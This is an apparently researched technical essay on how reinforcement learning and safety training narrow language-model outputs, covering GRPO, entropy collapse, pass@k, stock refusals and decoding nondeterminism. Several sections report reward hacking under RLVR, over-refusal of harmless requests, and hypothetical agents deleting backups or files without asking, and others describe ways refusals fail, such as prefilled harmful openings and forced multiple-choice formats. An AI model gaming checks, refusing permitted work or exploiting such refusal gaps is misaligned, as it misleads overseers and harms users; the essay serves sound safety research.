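These experiments used poems, surveys, random numbers, programs and everyday requests, and none measured a harm rate. Jiang and colleagues filtered out toxic requests first. A model that always compares time to a river may still refuse inconsistently, as chat models did in Larsen's tests.

The formula for π* also applies to harmful answers. Suppose half of the reference model's answers in some context are harmful, every harmful answer gets a reward 1 lower than every harmless one, and β is 0.1. At the optimum, the harm rate is about 1 in 22,000. If the reward model is wrong about that context and scores the harmful answers higher by the same amount, the harm rate rises to 99.995%. The rate doesn't reach exactly 0% or 100% in either case, because exp(r/β) is always positive, so the optimum never rules out an answer that the reference model could give.

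Typicality bias can also make a harmful answer either more or less likely. Suppose one of the three answers in the example is harmful, but raters don't notice and consider all three equally useful. If the harmful answer's probability starts at 0.2, it falls to 0.05, but if it starts at 0.5, it rises to 0.78.

Jang and colleagues didn't test choices in which one option was harmful, so we don't know whether the large logit gaps they found occur there. If the safe action's logit is 14 higher, the model picks the harmful action about once in 1.2 million samples at temperature 1. If the harmful action's logit is 14 higher, the safe action is just as rare, and even at temperature 2 it appears in fewer than one in a thousand samples.

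More variety isn't always an improvement either. A model that refuses a dangerous request 95% of the time has a collision ratio of 0.905. If the right response is always to refuse, this model is too varied by Skobelev and colleagues' measure, and training that made its choices more diverse would raise its harm rate above 5%.

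## How reinforcement learning on reasoning narrows behaviour

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program rather than a judge marks the answers. The program gives no extra credit for familiar wording, so typicality bias shouldn't arise. RLVR still usually narrows a model's answers, because each update gives most of the new probability to correct answers that were already common.

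### One step of GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Earlier methods typically trained a second network, about as large as the model, to estimate an answer's likely score. GRPO estimates this from the scores of the model's other answers to the same question.

The model first samples a group of answers, 64 per question in DeepSeekMath and eight in several later studies. Each answer gets a reward r_i, which in RLVR is usually 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it's wrong. The trainer then calculates the answer's advantage:

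A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The trainer adjusts the weights to make tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely, then samples new groups from the updated model. If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

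### Why likely answers gain most

A common answer gets more reinforcement than a rare one because it appears in more groups. Suppose a question has three possible answers, and treat each as a single option with its own logit. Averaged over many samples, the update to answer i's logit is proportional to p_i × (r_i − mean reward), where p_i is the answer's current probability and r_i is its reward. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes the size of the step but not the proportions.

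| Answer | Reward | Probability at the start | After one large step | When C has fallen to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50% | 59% | 89% |
| B | 1 | 10% | 10% | 6% |
| C | 0 | 40% | 31% | 5% |

A and B are equally correct, but A's logit rises five times as fast because A is five times as common. B's probability barely rises at first and then falls, and entropy drops from 1.36 bits to 0.61. Sampling in groups of eight puts B at a further disadvantage, since 43% of the groups contain no example of B.

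*Back to Basics* (Li, Goncharova and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that the standard objective reinforces the most likely correct paths too much and suppresses valid alternatives. Clipping, which keeps one batch from changing the model too much, can add to the problem. The trainer stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a set fraction, often 20%. If the trainer makes several updates from one batch, a token at 80% can rise to 96% before it reaches the limit, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%.

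### The relation between entropy and reward

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that token entropy dropped sharply early in training in every run that did nothing to prevent it. The experiments covered three training algorithms and eleven open models from four families (summarised in Leon Ericsson's 2025 blog post of the same title). After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, the models had lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual gain in performance.

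Cui and colleagues fitted a simple formula to these runs:

R = −a × e^H + b

In the formula R = b − ae^H, R is the score on test problems, H is the average token entropy in nats, and a and b are constants fitted to the model and data. The formula implies that the score has a ceiling of b − a, which the model reaches when its entropy is zero. If a = 10 and b = 60, the score rises from 32.8 at H = 1 to 43.5 at H = 0.5 and 50 at H = 0. According to Ericsson, a fit to the first 36 steps predicted the scores over the next 200 with a typical error of about 1%, and the constants hardly depended on the algorithm.

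The fit shows that entropy and score move together, but not that a model has to lose entropy to improve. The ceiling also depends on the training method. A 32-billion-parameter model averaged 52.2% on seven mathematics tests with one of Cui and colleagues' remedies and 45.8% with ordinary GRPO, according to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running that remedy in an open-source training library.

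Entropy falls when the covariance between an answer's log-probability and its advantage is positive. Rewarding a common answer or penalising a rare one sharpens the distribution, and doing the opposite flattens it. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise identifies tokens with positive advantages as the main cause of entropy collapse. It also reports that models with more severe collapse were worse calibrated, meaning their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right.

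Entropy doesn't always fall. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes the opposite failure, "entropy explosion", in which a model becomes so random that training stops working. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports both failures in successive versions of one search agent, so both can occur outside mathematics.

### Pass@k

Token entropy is a poor proxy for useful diversity, so most of the debate about narrowing relies on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Estimating pass@k by substituting the observed share of correct answers for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives results that are too low on average. If the true success rate on a problem is 10%, for example, pass@10 is 65%, but estimates made this way from ten samples average only 49%.

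Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the estimator that most studies now use. The tester draws n samples, with n at least as large as k, and counts the c correct ones:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the probability that k answers picked at random from the n samples are all wrong. The tester calculates the result for each problem, then averages the results. In the ten-sample case, this estimator gives 65% on average. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

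Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@16. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 20% of the time, while a trained model solves five of them 80% of the time and never solves the other five. If samples are independent, training raises average pass@1 from 20% to 40% but lowers average pass@16 from about 97% to about 50%.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Pass@4 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
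| Base model | 20% | 36% | 59% | 97% |
| Trained model | 40% | 48% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model succeeds twice as often as the base model on a single attempt. The base model overtakes it at four attempts and solves nearly every problem by 16, while further sampling does not improve the trained model's results.

### Whether training adds new solutions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RLVR. The trained versions did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

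In one experiment, the researchers followed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model through GRPO training. These are its scores on 821 problems that weren't in the training set:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

First attempts succeeded almost three times as often, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell by 5.2 percentage points, or about 43 problems. This loss is much smaller than in the invented example, and it didn't always appear. On the same problems, the Reinforce++ algorithm scored 69.7% at pass@256, slightly above the base model. On an easier test, GRPO's pass@256 was one point above the base model's after 150 steps and fell below it only later.

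The lists of solved problems show the change more directly. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19 of the same 23. Among 51 programming problems, the trained model failed on four that its starting model could solve and solved one that its starting model couldn't. But with a few hundred samples, "can't solve" only means that success is rare. If a model fails 256 times in a row, its success rate could still be as high as about 1.2% by the rule of three.

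#### Lucky guesses

Pass@k counts lucky guesses as correct, so it could overstate the ability of a base model whose answers vary more. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right answer to a given problem. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had at least one for five of six, and the trained model for four of six.

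These checks cover few problems, but they give no sign that the base model depended more on luck. The curves had the same shape in the programming results, which are stronger evidence because it's very hard to pass a full set of tests by guessing.

#### Lower entropy as an explanation

The trained models may simply have been sampled too narrowly. Yue and colleagues used temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 for both models. With two options at 90% and 10%, a decoder that applies temperature first lowers the less likely one to 2.5%, and top-p then removes it. If training had lowered a useful option to 10%, the model might therefore never produce it at these settings.

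To test this, the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's. On one contest, that took a temperature of 0.9, at which the 10% option would survive truncation. The trained model improved slightly at large k but still trailed the base model. So the training had changed which answers were likely, and raising the temperature afterwards didn't reverse that.

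#### Longer training and newer methods

Yue and colleagues trained for up to 450 steps, which may be too few for a model to discover anything new. Within that range, more training lowered pass@256, but they leave open whether a model trained at a larger scale would eventually overtake the base model. Sampling 32 answers per question instead of eight slightly raised pass@k, though the base model still scored higher at large k. Adding a small KL penalty, which holds the model closer to its starting point, greatly lowered pass@128.

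*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts the finding for standard RLVR but argues that other training schedules can go further. It attributes the limit to problems for which no sampled answer is correct, which leaves nothing to reinforce. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight samples contains a correct answer only 0.8% of the time. The paper counts ability as having grown only if the trained model solves problems that the base model can't solve with the same large number of samples.

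Li and colleagues changed GRPO so that correct answers in which the model was already confident got less reinforcement. They call the result ProGRPO. These are averages over six mathematics tests:

| Model | Training | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 23.6% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GRPO | 37.6% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ProGRPO | 43.3% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | None | 23.2% | 62.9% |
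| Qwen2.5 32B | GRPO | 47.9% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | ProGRPO | 52.7% | 72.2% |

Both models solved more problems within 32 attempts after ProGRPO training than before it, so RLVR can raise pass@1 without lowering pass@32. But 32 attempts are too few to show that the training taught the models anything new. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 30% of problems within 32 attempts before training and 53% after. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the same base model solved 77% within 1,024 attempts.

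*LaDi-RL* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reports a trained model that surpasses its base model at pass@k. The model plans its reasoning in a continuous space before writing any text. Before reinforcement learning, it had supervised training on a large set of examples, including, for the mathematics tests, reasoning written by a stronger model. Yue and colleagues found that learning from a stronger model's reasoning expands what a model can solve, so the new solutions may have come from the supervised training rather than from reinforcement learning.

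On this evidence, ordinary GRPO mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, and slightly reduces coverage. This may not hold for leading commercial systems, because the models in these experiments were small by current standards and answered each problem in a single pass. Yue and colleagues suggest that training at larger scale, and training agents that interact with an environment, might overcome the limit.

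### When a harmful strategy earns reward

RLVR reinforces any answer that passes the check, including answers that earn the reward without doing the task. This is called reward hacking, and an example is a coding agent that writes code to pass the specific tests instead of fixing the bug. Whether training removes a rare hack or makes it the default depends largely on which other answers earn reward.

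If a model tries a hack once in 1,000 attempts and solves an easy problem honestly 80% of the time, the honest solution is 800 times as common as the hack and gets 800 times the reinforcement. The hack becomes rarer, even though the checker gives it full reward. On a problem that the model can't solve honestly, the hack is the only answer that gets any reward. At that rate, a group of 64 answers contains the hack about 6% of the time. A single hack among 63 failures has an advantage of 7.9, compared with 0.5 for a correct answer in a group where 80% succeed.

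Hacking grows slowly at first and then speeds up. In small controlled experiments, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) relates its growth rate to p(1 − p), where p is the current probability of a hack. That factor is about 250 times larger when p is 50% than when p is 0.1%. A developer who checks for hacking early in training may therefore see almost none, even if it's about to spread.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found less hacking when the training problems were easier, as this arithmetic would predict. Doubling the training from 400 to 800 steps left the hacking rate almost unchanged, so the easier problems didn't just delay hacking. Hacking can therefore level off before it becomes the model's main behaviour.

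#### Hacking rates before and after training

*Countdown-Code* (2026) trained three models in an environment where they could cheat, then measured hacking on HumanEval, Chen and colleagues' set of 164 programming problems. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested agents with tools and compared DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero, which share a base model. DeepSeek used mostly supervised training to turn that base into V3, but trained R1-Zero from it with reinforcement learning, without a supervised stage first.

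| Comparison | Hacking rate without RLVR | Hacking rate with RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, *Countdown-Code* | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, *Countdown-Code* | 3% | 38% |
| Qwen3 8B, *Countdown-Code* | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | 0.4–0.8% | 12–16% |

The Qwen3 row is the cleanest comparison because its first figure comes from just before reinforcement learning. The other two Qwen models also went through supervised fine-tuning between the measurements, and that stage raised their hacking rates too. The DeepSeek models differ in all of their post-training, so *Reward Hacking Benchmark* treats the gap between them as strong evidence of an association rather than a clean test of one cause. It found a gap in the same direction at every developer that offered both kinds of model.

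Cheating also appears when a language model marks the answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, with another model marking each answer against a list of criteria. When GPT-4o mini was the marker, the scores it gave rose sharply, while scores from a stronger reference panel rose much less and then levelled off. A better marker reduced the problem, but throughout training the panel still rejected some of the criteria that the marker had newly credited.

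#### From mathematics to harm

All these hacking rates are averages, so they don't show whether training makes hacking consistent within a task. The best clue comes from mathematics, where Yue and colleagues found that after RLVR, more problems had success rates near 100%, more had a rate of zero, and fewer had low rates in between. Hacking rates on individual tasks may also move toward zero or 100%, since the same updates drive hacking, but this is an inference.

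If it does split that way, repeated testing becomes less informative. Suppose the successes in the pass@k example were cheats. A tester who runs each of the ten tasks 16 times will catch the base model cheating on almost all of them, but the trained model on only five. The trained model looks safer by that count, although it is twice as likely as the base model to cheat when a user runs a task once.

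Applying this to other kinds of harm requires a further inference. A mathematics checker gives no reward for instructions on making a poison, so RLVR does not directly make such answers more or less common. It could affect them only indirectly, through the weights that all of the model's answers share, and none of these experiments measured that.

Harm that accompanies a successful answer is closer to the mathematical case. Suppose an agent can fix a bug in two ways that both pass the tests, but one also deletes a backup that the tests don't check. The two fixes earn the same reward, like answers A and B in the first example, so the more common fix becomes more common and the other becomes rarer. Training will probably make the deletion rarer if the model starts out deleting the backup in one successful run out of six, and routine if it starts out deleting it in five out of six.

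## How safety training concentrates refusals

Refusals are among the least varied things a chat model writes, because the same refusal fits almost any harmful request. Safety training pairs thousands of different requests with a few stock phrases, and each of these examples raises the probability of the same opening tokens. Examples of ordinary answers spread their effect over many tokens because each answer has to fit its question, but refusal examples concentrate it on a few, which produces an extreme case of mode collapse.

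### A few openings for many requests

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, gave two models 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions from the same public dataset and compared the first five words of the answers. The most common opening accounted for about 1% of answers to the harmless instructions and over 20% of answers to the harmful ones. The effect was stronger in Llama 3 8B, which began half its answers to harmful instructions with "I cannot provide information". Self-BLEU, which rises as answers share more of their wording, was also much higher for the harmful instructions. These figures pool answers to different requests, so they measure how similar refusals are across requests, not how reliably a model refuses any one request.

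In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model to answer harmful requests in one of three ways: with a fixed refusal, with a fixed sentence on an unrelated subject, or with a response written for each request. The model learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 training steps and also produced them for harmful requests it hadn't seen. It never settled on a single text for the third kind. The result for the unrelated sentence indicates that a model can learn a stock refusal as an arbitrary string to output whenever a request looks harmful, without learning anything about why the request is harmful.

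Stock refusals also become less reliable when a model is trained further on harmless instructions. Zhang and colleagues trained three base models on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions, then trained them on another 10,000 harmless ones. The table gives the share of harmful test requests that got a harmful answer. The "natural" responses explained what was wrong with the particular request.

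| Model | Stock refusals, after safety training | Stock refusals, after further training | Natural responses, after safety training | Natural responses, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49% | 75% | 29% | 59% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 87% | 11% | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B | 42% | 80% | 35% | 61% |

Natural responses did better at both points, but part of their later advantage was already present at the earlier point. Qwen's harm rate rose by 30 percentage points with natural responses and by 26 with stock refusals. The natural responses were also much longer, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from that of fitting the request.

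### The entropy gap

Stock phrases should have low token entropy, because each word makes the next one easy to predict. In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured this on 1,000 jailbreak attempts, which are harmful requests written to get past a model's refusals. They calculated each answer's average token entropy and compared the safe answers, mostly refusals, with the harmful ones.

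| Model | Entropy of safe answers | Entropy of harmful answers | Chance that a harmful answer has the higher entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.16 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.67 | 1.16 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.91 | 1.41 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.65 | 1.02 | 72% |

The last column is an estimate for one safe and one harmful answer picked at random, calculated from the reported effect sizes assuming both groups are normally distributed with the same spread. The averages are far apart, but the groups overlap too much for entropy to identify individual harmful answers reliably. Words that express refusal or name a risk had the lowest entropy, and words that signal willingness to help, such as "Certainly", had the highest.

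Shen and colleagues used the gap as a training signal. Their method, Safety Instincts Reinforcement Learning (SIRL), samples four answers to each prompt and rewards each one with the negative of its average token entropy. The training otherwise follows GRPO, and nobody labels any answer as safe or harmful. Llama 3.1 8B resisted 84.3% of jailbreak attempts before this training and 99.1% after it, averaged over 20 kinds of jailbreak. Random rewards left the original rate almost unchanged at 85.2%, and rewarding high entropy lowered it to 72.1%.

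### Safety or familiarity

Shen and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence that models "know" when they should refuse. A simpler explanation is that models have had far more training in refusing than in giving harmful answers. Their theory supports this explanation because it derives the low entropy from a small set of refusal templates learned in training. The unrelated sentence in Zhang and colleagues' experiment had nothing to do with safety, yet it would presumably also have had very low entropy once the model had learned it.

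To test whether high entropy is a sign of danger or only of open-ended writing, researchers could compare refusals with helpful answers to harmless questions. If the helpful answers have as much entropy as the harmful ones, then high entropy is a sign of open-ended writing. Shen and colleagues' statistical comparison covers only safe and harmful answers, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

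The training results also fit the familiarity explanation. The prompts had no labels, but they came from a dataset built for safety training, and the most familiar answer to such prompts is usually a refusal. With longer training, the models began to refuse some harmless questions, which is partly why the researchers stopped at 30 steps. We would expect these refusals if the training rewarded stock phrases rather than recognising danger.

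Shen and colleagues acknowledge the worry that the reward favors familiar responses, but reply that this may be desirable for safety. That is reasonable if the familiar response is the right one. But the same reward would strengthen a harmful habit just as readily, because it is calculated without regard to the answer's effects.

### Dependence on the first few tokens

The concentration of openings on a few phrases matters because the rest of an answer tends to follow from how it begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) examined how models began their answers to 330 harmful requests. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

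The researchers then made base models, which had no safety training, start their answers with a refusal phrase. Llama 2's harm rate fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, and Gemma's fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The models had already learned in pretraining that "I cannot" rarely introduces instructions. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect by changing only how answers begin.

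Qi and colleagues compared the predictions of safety-trained and base models at every token of written harmful answers. The KL divergence between their predictions was much larger at the first few tokens than later on. When the safety-trained models were given the beginning of a harmful response to continue, their harm rate rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

Ordinary training gives a model little practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer. People who write example refusals put the refusal at the start, not after a paragraph of harmful advice. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalized for continuing one.

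*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) also found that refusal depends on the first tokens of an answer. It gave Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter base model 200 unsafe prompts and fixed how some of the answers began. When the answer began with "I'm sorry", only seven of roughly 1,600 samples failed to refuse, and a judge labelled none of the seven harmful. When the opening was not fixed, the judge labelled 62% of the non-refusals harmful, although that label included answers that only repeated the request.

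*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, but a different training method can change this. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a staged version of DPO suppressed harmful text about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between the 20th and 100th tokens. *ShallowDefend* instead trains a model to assess the request before committing to an answer. The effect of training then peaks around the token where the model states its decision, so the choice is still concentrated around one point, but later in the response.

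### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, which gives it a chance to reconsider. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that open models with up to about 20 billion parameters made little use of that chance. A simple classifier predicted from each model's internal state at the first thinking token whether the final answer would be a refusal. Given one harmful request that the model went on to refuse and one that it complied with, the classifier scored the refused request as the likelier refusal 84% to 95% of the time. The text of that first token was almost useless for prediction.

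This doesn't show that each request's outcome is fixed in advance, because the classifier saw only one answer per request and may mainly have learned which requests a model tends to refuse. But Ri and colleagues also examined places where the thinking switched between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance. About three-quarters of these switches came when the outcome was already settled, meaning at least 95% of answers sampled from that point went the same way.

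Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, looked at how answers to the same prompt vary. They sampled five lines of reasoning for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers from each line. Some prompts led to both refusals and compliance, but answers that followed the same line of reasoning mostly agreed, so the outcome for these prompts depended mainly on the random draws during the reasoning.

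In a version of Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of reasoning often settled whether the model complied. Two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00, where 1 is full compliance. In GPT-OSS 20B, the outcome was settled more gradually. The researchers picked prompts where the reasoning mattered most, so these cases are probably not typical.

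A model can also choose between refusing and complying at the end of its thinking. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a classifier to estimate from a model's internal state how likely it was to refuse. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the estimate stayed high through most of the thinking and dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. They trained the classifier only on final tokens, so its estimates for the middle of the thinking are less certain. But disabling about 3% of the attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, brought the success rate of attacks below 10%, which suggests that the drop was a cause of compliance.

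None of this shows how concentrated refusals are in the leading commercial systems, where a refusal may not come from the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A separate classifier run by the provider blocked 17.4% of them, and the model refused another 6.2%. Almost three-quarters of the apparent refusals therefore came from the classifier and are not evidence of how the model samples its answers.

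### Why answers split into two groups

If one early choice determines the rest of an answer, repeated answers to the same request fall into two groups instead of varying smoothly. Suppose a harmful answer would contain 20 dangerous details. One model reveals each detail independently 10% of the time. Another refuses at the start 90% of the time and otherwise reveals everything. Both reveal two details per answer on average. The first will practically never give all 20 in one answer, but ten samples from the second have a 65% chance of including the full set.

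A chat model's harm rate in a given context is therefore roughly the probability that it doesn't open with a refusal, multiplied by the harm rate of the answers that follow. An unusual opening may still lead to a refusal. In Howard and colleagues' test, about half of the openings that differed from the greedy one did.

Some responses also fall between refusal and full compliance. In *RefusalBench*, models fully complied with 52.8% of biology prompts, partly complied with 15.8% and directly refused 29.1%. Many of the flips that Larsen recorded were between refusal and partial help.

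Automatic graders can make the split look cleaner than it is, because they may count an answer as safe when the model apologises and then helps anyway. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) added refusal phrases to the start of harmful answers, and all seven safety classifiers it reports on then relabelled some of those answers as harmless. The classifiers' training data may explain this. One dataset had no examples of harmful answers that began with a refusal, and in another they made up only 0.58% of refusals.

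### Harmful actions by agents

An agent can refuse an openly harmful task at the start, as a chat model does. But many harmful actions arise in the middle of a harmless task, and the opening of the first reply has very little effect on them. If a chat model has a 5% chance of complying with a harmful request, the risk for that answer falls close to zero once the model has begun to refuse. An agent with a 0.1% chance of harm at each of 50 independent steps starts with about the same total risk, but after 25 safe steps it still has about a 2.5% chance of doing harm.

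The required format may also leave no room for a refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked two models questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking, in both open and multiple-choice form. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even of questions they usually refused in open form. The instruction to answer with a letter caused most of the effect. This failure is milder than it sounds, because choosing a letter reveals much less than writing an explanation. Agents also have to write tool calls in a set format, which could suppress refusals in the same way, but the study didn't test agents.

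Agents also have no standard phrase for declining a harmful step. Depending on the task, the safe action may be to ask the user, choose another file, make a backup first or stop, so safety training can't concentrate probability on one opening that suits every case. The agent may have to judge whether an action is harmful, and examples of refused chat requests give it little practice at that.

The entropy gap could reverse. Suppose an agent clearing disk space can either run a familiar delete command or ask which files matter. The command is usually written one way, while the question could be worded in many, so deletion would have the lower average token entropy. A reward like SIRL's would then train the agent to delete the files without asking.

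## Why outputs still vary at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the decoder always takes the token with the highest logit, so there is no random draw. A user who sends the same prompt twice can still get two different answers, because the logits can change slightly between runs. These changes affect the answer only when the top two tokens are almost tied.

### From rounding to a different answer

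Computers store most numbers to a limited number of significant digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding 1,000 and 4 first gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

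Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), and a single logit depends on an enormous number of such additions. The small programs that carry them out, called kernels, divide the work in the fastest way. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the fastest way depends on the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. With a large batch, each GPU core can calculate whole sums by itself. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and combine their partial results, which changes the order of the additions.

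Servers group requests as they arrive, so the batch size depends on how busy the service is. The number of other requests can therefore affect an answer, although their text doesn't leak into it. The kernels that a language model uses to generate text give identical results for identical batches, so the variation comes from changes in traffic. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that outputs vary because GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order.

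A small change in the logits matters only if it reverses the order of the top two tokens. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared 32,640 token choices by a small Qwen2.5 model, first with each text processed alone and then in batches of 32. The top token changed in 62 cases. Processing the texts alone a second time changed nothing. In all 62 cases, the top two logits had been less than 0.05 apart, a probability split of about 51 to 49 at temperature 1. Only 4.3% of the choices were that close.

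That test used fp16, a 16-bit number format. Bfloat16, which is common in practice, is a coarser 16-bit format. On another GPU, the same model had 45 flips with fp16, 320 with bfloat16, and none with 32-bit numbers, which take about twice the memory and computation.

Larger batches don't always cause more changes. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one prompt to Qwen3 8B gave a different answer in a batch of 8 but not in batches of 32 or 128. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found that batching changed the gap between the top two logits in more than half of the choices with 256-token texts and in none with 512-token texts. A tester who used only the longer texts would wrongly conclude that the model was deterministic.

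One flipped token can change the rest of an answer, because the model computes every later token from a different context. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found in *MarginGate* that batching flipped 0.3% to 1.3% of token choices in five open models on mathematics and coding tests. If each token has an independent 0.5% chance of flipping, 63% of 200-token answers will contain at least one flip. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) observed in *LLM-42* that answers often matched for hundreds of tokens, but most had hardly any matching text after the first difference.

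Thinking Machines Lab gave the best-known demonstration when it asked Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct completions of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were identical in all 1,000 completions. At the 103rd, 992 completions gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

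The company then replaced the kernels with ones that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property known as batch invariance. All 1,000 completions were then identical, which is strong evidence for the explanation. The 80 distinct texts don't necessarily contain 80 different accounts of Feynman's life, however. For example, both birthplaces given are correct, since Queens is part of New York City.

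### Other reasons an answer can change

Above temperature zero, a seed makes the decoder's random draws repeatable, but it doesn't keep the logits identical between runs. If a draw falls very close to the boundary between two tokens, a rounding difference can change which one the decoder picks. Repeating a sampled answer exactly therefore requires both a seed and consistent arithmetic.

Different hardware can change an answer even if the batch stays the same. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran an automatic search for the fastest kernel settings on three types of Nvidia GPU. The search chose the same settings on all three GPUs for only three of nine typical calculations. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, found that even on the same hardware, switching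 the number format between bfloat16 and fp16 changed the greedy answers to between 49% and 100% of prompts, depending on the model and test.

These differences can affect test scores. Cooper and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Yuan and colleagues ran reasoning models under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Accuracy on a mathematics contest varied by up to 9%, and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens.

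Sometimes the model or the prompt has changed without the user knowing. Joshi and colleagues point out that a provider can update a model without changing its name. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so tests that ran past midnight sent the model different text. This alone made up to 37.6% of prompts appear to give different answers on different GPUs.

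Researchers can't always identify the cause of the variation. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), a study of agents working in Polish, researchers ran each of three models on 60 pairs of identical tasks at temperature zero. Both runs had the same number of steps and tokens in 46 pairs for one model, and in 32 and 31 pairs for the other two. Rounding could explain the differences, but the researchers left the cause open because a separate set of 80 runs came out exactly the same when they repeated it with different GPU software.

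### The cost of batch invariance

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't adapt to the size of the batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a server running Qwen3 8B took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with ordinary kernels. It took 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one, 62% longer than with ordinary kernels.

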